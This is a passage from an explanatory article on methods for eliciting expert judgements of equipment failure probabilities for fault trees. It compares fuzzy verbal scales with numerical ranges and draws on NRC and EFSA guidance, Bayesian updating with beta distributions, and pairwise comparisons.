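The analyst can score an estimate by counting how many powers of ten separate it from the recorded value. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both score 1, and the typical gap at the refinery would score about 2.1. A safety analyst may want to report underestimates separately, because they are more dangerous.

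The analyst also has to score the ranges. For the percentile answers, the analyst counts how many recorded rates fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which should be about 27 of the 30. For the fuzzy answers, the analyst must choose an equivalent alpha-cut in advance. If the triangles set limits on probabilities as possibility theory requires, the cut at 0.1 should contain the recorded rate at least 90% of the time. A standard fuzzy study reports no range after defuzzification, so the analyst would have to convert both ends of the cut with Onisawa's formula.

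With 30 failures, the test could detect only a fairly clear difference between the methods. Even if two methods were equally good, one or the other would come closer to the record on 21 or more of the 30 failures about one time in 25. A lead on fewer than 21 would therefore be weak evidence. If a few plants ran the same test and pooled their results, they could detect smaller differences.

The test would also be easier than the job fuzzy elicitation is meant for, because the participants would have seen many of these failures, while nobody has seen the new alarm fail. A good result would support using the method on equipment somewhat rarer or newer than the test items, but would be little evidence for using it on a reactor vessel. A bad result would be more conclusive, because a method that can't turn an engineer's knowledge of a familiar pump into roughly the right number is unlikely to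 do better with an unfamiliar alarm.

The refinery could start testing the method without asking experts any new questions. The team already has 128 published answers from four real experts. Someone would only have to count from the unit's maintenance logs how often each of the 32 failures had occurred.

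## When should an analyst ask for words, and when for numbers?

Until someone runs such a test, analysts have to choose a method on other grounds, and it is best to start with the output they need. A program that sorts cases needs rules, which people naturally write in words, while a fault tree needs a probability, preferably with a range.

Drawing on their work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Meyer, Butterfield and colleagues suggest in *Guidelines for Eliciting Expert Judgment as Probabilities or Fuzzy Logic* (2000) that analysts look at what the experts already produce. Engineers whose reports contain percentiles, confidence intervals or points on a plot can probably answer in numbers, while those who describe results in phrases may prefer fuzzy terms. Fuzzy terms also suit very imprecise knowledge and products that have to run without an expert present.

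People who dislike the word "probability" may be comfortable with counts. In one project, car engineers had to predict the reliability of new parts before any test data existed. The design engineers thought in incidents per thousand vehicles and the manufacturing engineers in parts per million, so the analysts asked each group for an expected number in its own units, with a reasonable best and worst case. The analysts turned the answers into probability distributions and updated them as test results came in.

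The other project was an instrument that helps customs agents check whether a package contains the radioactive material on its label. A detector produces a plot with blurred peaks, and specialists wrote rules that grade each peak's shape from "very very good" to "somewhat somewhat good". For one sample, barium-133 matched to a degree of 0.94, iodine-131 to 0.49 and xenon-133 to 0.17. These degrees are not probabilities and don't need to be, because a novice user sees only the best match. The specialists could also test their rules on a large database of spectra and keep the rules that worked.

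A missing failure probability is much more like the car problem. Yet Meyer and colleagues treat the experts' preference as the main consideration, once the analyst has cleared up any misconceptions. They add that analysts who need a probability distribution can still use fuzzy elicitation and derive the distribution afterwards. This is poor advice for risk parameters. Most people prefer words, so following their preference would nearly always mean using words, and the tank alarm's probability changed by a factor of 385 at the step where words are converted to probabilities. Words are a good choice when nobody needs a probability, for example when a team lists failure modes or does a first screening of a design.

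### What each approach costs

Ticking words takes experts little time, but writing fuzzy rules can take much longer than giving probabilities, as two Los Alamos studies of an ageing defence technology show. In one, about seven people gave probabilities with uncertainty ranges in interviews of about an hour. In the other, two experts each spent about 20 hours over two years working out fuzzy rules and membership functions. The studies differed in other ways, so the ratio of 20 to 1 is only a rough guide. But a fuzzy study clearly loses much of its time advantage if experts define their own terms.

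Formal elicitation of numbers can also take a lot of time and effort. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* describes a ten-step process with up to three workshops, none longer than three days because people tire. The experts should have the data at least a month beforehand, and workshops become hard to manage with more than six or seven people making judgements.

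*Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a smaller online workshop that followed the same principles. It had six experts, lasted two and a half hours and used about seven pages of preparatory material. The workshop collected advice on how to estimate the time operators need to respond to an event. It did not collect numerical judgements, so a panel giving percentiles would probably need longer.

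The fairest objection to asking for numbers is that experts need training to give them. In an NRC project on leaking valves, the failure rates were generally one in 100 million per hour or lower, and most of the experts did not usually work with such low figures. In another project, on human error, some experts gave very low probabilities and admitted that they had no idea what the numbers meant. After some practice with rare events, their estimates became more consistent. Ticking "very low" would have been more comfortable for these experts, but they would have understood the rate no better, and the number would have come from the analyst's scale.

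### What regulators ask for

When NRC staff were preparing the guidance, colleagues asked them to cover fuzzy logic along with other uses of expert judgement, but the published version has no section on it. NRC warns that words for uncertainty "can mask important, often critical, differences between the views of different experts".

The guidance is for NRC's own staff and is not legally binding, so it doesn't forbid a fuzzy study. A study that follows it must preserve every expert's answer, explain how the analyst treated outliers, and show how disagreement could affect the decision. A fuzzy study can do all this if it prints the experts' words. But NRC also wants the result to represent the centre and range of views among specialists, and a single defuzzified number doesn't show that range.

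NRC's staff also insist that elicitation is no substitute for data that someone could collect. In its 1996 position on nuclear waste repositories, NRC already expected expert judgement to supplement data and analysis. By that standard, the refinery panel's verbal ratings of 28 events would be hard to defend as replacements for the events' published failure rates. NRC's expectations may change again, since in August 2026 it invited comments on *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* for reviewing risk assessments.

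The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) leans further towards numbers. It defines formal elicitation as a documented process that produces a probability distribution (*Commissioned training in Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, 2025). It also pays for the training this requires. Fera Science (2015) ran a two-day course three times for 73 people, and a four-year programme began in 2025. For less formal work, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes a "semi-formal" version in which working group members may state approximate probabilities.

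### Words with their ranges printed beside them

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (EFSA, 2018) recommends a scale for such approximate judgements, in which "likely" means 66–90%, "unlikely" means 10–33% and "extremely unlikely" means 1–5%. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that EFSA adapted the scale from climate reports and changed the ranges so that they no longer overlap.

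For *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, an opinion on turning animal by-products into fertiliser, experts used the scale to say how sure they were that treatments would kill enough microbes. They had nearly five weeks to make 52 judgements on their own, could enter a different range, and were encouraged to give reasons. For *Microbiological safety of aged meat*, five experts individually judged five statements, then reached a consensus in discussion.

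The bottom category on EFSA's scale is 0–1%, which would put a sticking alarm and a bursting reactor vessel in the same box. A safety analyst needs a scale in powers of ten. Suppose the experts agree that the tank's alarm fails between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 time in 1,000, and that the operator misses it between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10. The valve's yearly failure probability is 0.02, from records. The analyst calculates the tree once with both lower ends and once with both upper ends:

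- lowest: 0.02 × (1 − 0.9999 × 0.99) = 0.0002
- highest: 0.02 × (1 − 0.999 × 0.9) = 0.002

The tank overflows between once in 500 years and once in 5,000 years. If the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, the tank fails at both ends of the range, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a defuzzifier. If the limit were once in 1,000 years, the range would be too wide to show whether the tank meets it. Nearly all the width comes from the operator, so the analyst would know which question to study further.

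### Updating a judgement as records come in

New equipment eventually builds up records. An analyst can prepare for this by storing an expert's judgement as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), as if the expert had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. After each trial, the analyst adds 1 to *a* for a failure or 1 to *b* for a success.

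Suppose an expert thinks the operator misses about one alarm in ten, with a 90% range from 0.02 to 0.23. A beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 18 fits this. The plant then runs ten unannounced drills.

| | a, b | Average | 90% range | Yearly chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drills | 2, 18 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.23 | 0.0029 |
| No misses in ten | 2, 28 | 0.067 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.0023 |
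| Three misses in ten | 5, 25 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 0.0042 |

(The last column uses the original figures of 0.02 for the valve and 0.05 for the alarm.)

Ten drills change the average noticeably because misses are fairly common. For an alarm with a = 2 and b = 998, ten tests without a failure would lower the average only from 0.002 to 0.00198, and halving it would take a thousand failure-free tests.

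An analyst can't update a single converted probability like this, because it doesn't show how sure the experts were. The fuzzy result for the alarm, 0.00073, is consistent with a = 0.73 and b = 999.27, but also with values ten times as large. If the alarm then failed twice in its first hundred tests, the estimate would rise to 0.0025 with the smaller values but only to 0.0009 with the larger ones. An analyst who wants to learn from the first years of operation therefore needs a range from the start.

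### Comparing events in pairs

Some experts who can't estimate the probability of a leaking valve can still say whether it is more likely than a corroded battery. De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, used such comparisons to estimate how likely a European cargo spacecraft was to explode as it re-entered the atmosphere. Their fault tree had 11 basic events, and the engineers had little time to spare.

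1. **Cornerstone.** The expert picks the event they feel surest about and gives a range for its probability. For over-pressure in a battery, the range was 0.014 to 0.055.
2. **Comparisons.** The expert rates the other events as equally, moderately, strongly, very strongly or absolutely more or less probable, at least in comparison with the cornerstone.
3. **Weights.** The analyst looks up a score for each answer and takes the geometric mean of each event's scores.
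4. **Scaling.** The analyst multiplies the cornerstone's range by the ratio of the two events' weights and fits a beta distribution to the result.

For two events, "strongly less probable" works out at 0.23 times the cornerstone. If the cornerstone is the tank's valve, with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.04, an alarm that is "strongly less" likely to fail gets 0.0023 to 0.009. The scores are a convention, like the triangles on a fuzzy scale, but they are applied to a number that the expert gave. "Absolutely less probable" means only one-fifteenth, so a single comparison can't express a failure a thousand times rarer than the cornerstone. De Persis and colleagues used three cornerstones, one for each group of events, and consulted different experts about each group.

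They then converted the fault tree into a Bayesian network, so that observing whether any event happened would update the probabilities of the others. Every gate in the tree was an OR gate, so a re-entry without an explosion rules out all 11 basic events.

The experts' judgements gave a 17% chance of an explosion. De Persis and colleagues report that this fell to 10% after all five spacecraft re-entered without exploding, which is too large a drop. On the experts' figures, five clean re-entries had about a 40% chance of happening, so they are weak evidence. Adding 5 to b in each published beta distribution lowers the probability only to 16.5%. The printed formula for the simulation seems to omit a correction for the scale it samples on, which has the same effect as subtracting 1 from both parameters of every distribution. Making that subtraction gives 10%.

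The fitted distributions also have a problem. The one for the batteries runs from about 0.004 to 0.057, although the expert's lower limit was 0.014. Neither error is evidence against pairwise comparison itself. Readers can find these errors only because De Persis and colleagues printed every comparison, score and distribution.

### What a fuzzy study should disclose

An analyst who still chooses fuzzy elicitation should make it just as easy to redo the sums. For the tank's alarm, the necessary information fits in a small table:

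| Item | Entry for the alarm |
|---|---|
| Question, with its occasion | How possible is it that the alarm fails to sound when the tank fills too far? |
| Each expert's word | Supervisor and chief engineer "low"; technician and engineer "fairly low" |
| Scale | Six words; "low" is (0, 0.2, 0.4) and "fairly low" is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) |
| Weights and merging rule | 0.292, 0.292, 0.208 and 0.208; weighted sum |
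| Defuzzifier | Centroid, giving 0.283 |
| Conversion | Onisawa's formula with 2.301 and a cube root, giving 0.00073 |
| Same words, another defuzzifier | Area technique, giving 0.0000019 |

The experts' original words are the most important thing to report, because they let a reader change every later step. A reader can't recover four separate answers from one merged triangular fuzzy number. The analyst should also state whether real people gave the answers, which readers of Purba's reactor comparisons could easily have missed.

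The exact question matters because experts can misread it, and the mistake is harder to notice when they answer in words. In its project on human error, the NRC asked experts how likely a given condition was to cause an error. One expert instead estimated how often the condition arises, and the facilitator had to leave that judgement out. If the expert had answered only "low", the misunderstanding would have been much harder to spot.

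Meyer and colleagues also recommend recording each expert's assumptions, which tend to influence the answers, and comparing different experts' judgements. Their experts worried that readers would mistake the plotted results for test data, so the analysts labelled every result as subjective or expert judgement. A fault tree that mixes 0.00073 from a questionnaire with rates from a reliability database needs the same label.

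For the alternative calculation, the analyst should change the step that affects the result most, usually the defuzzifier, and carry both figures up to the top event. If they fall on opposite sides of the company's limit, the analyst can't tell from the words whether the tank is safe enough and should ask the experts for a numerical range.
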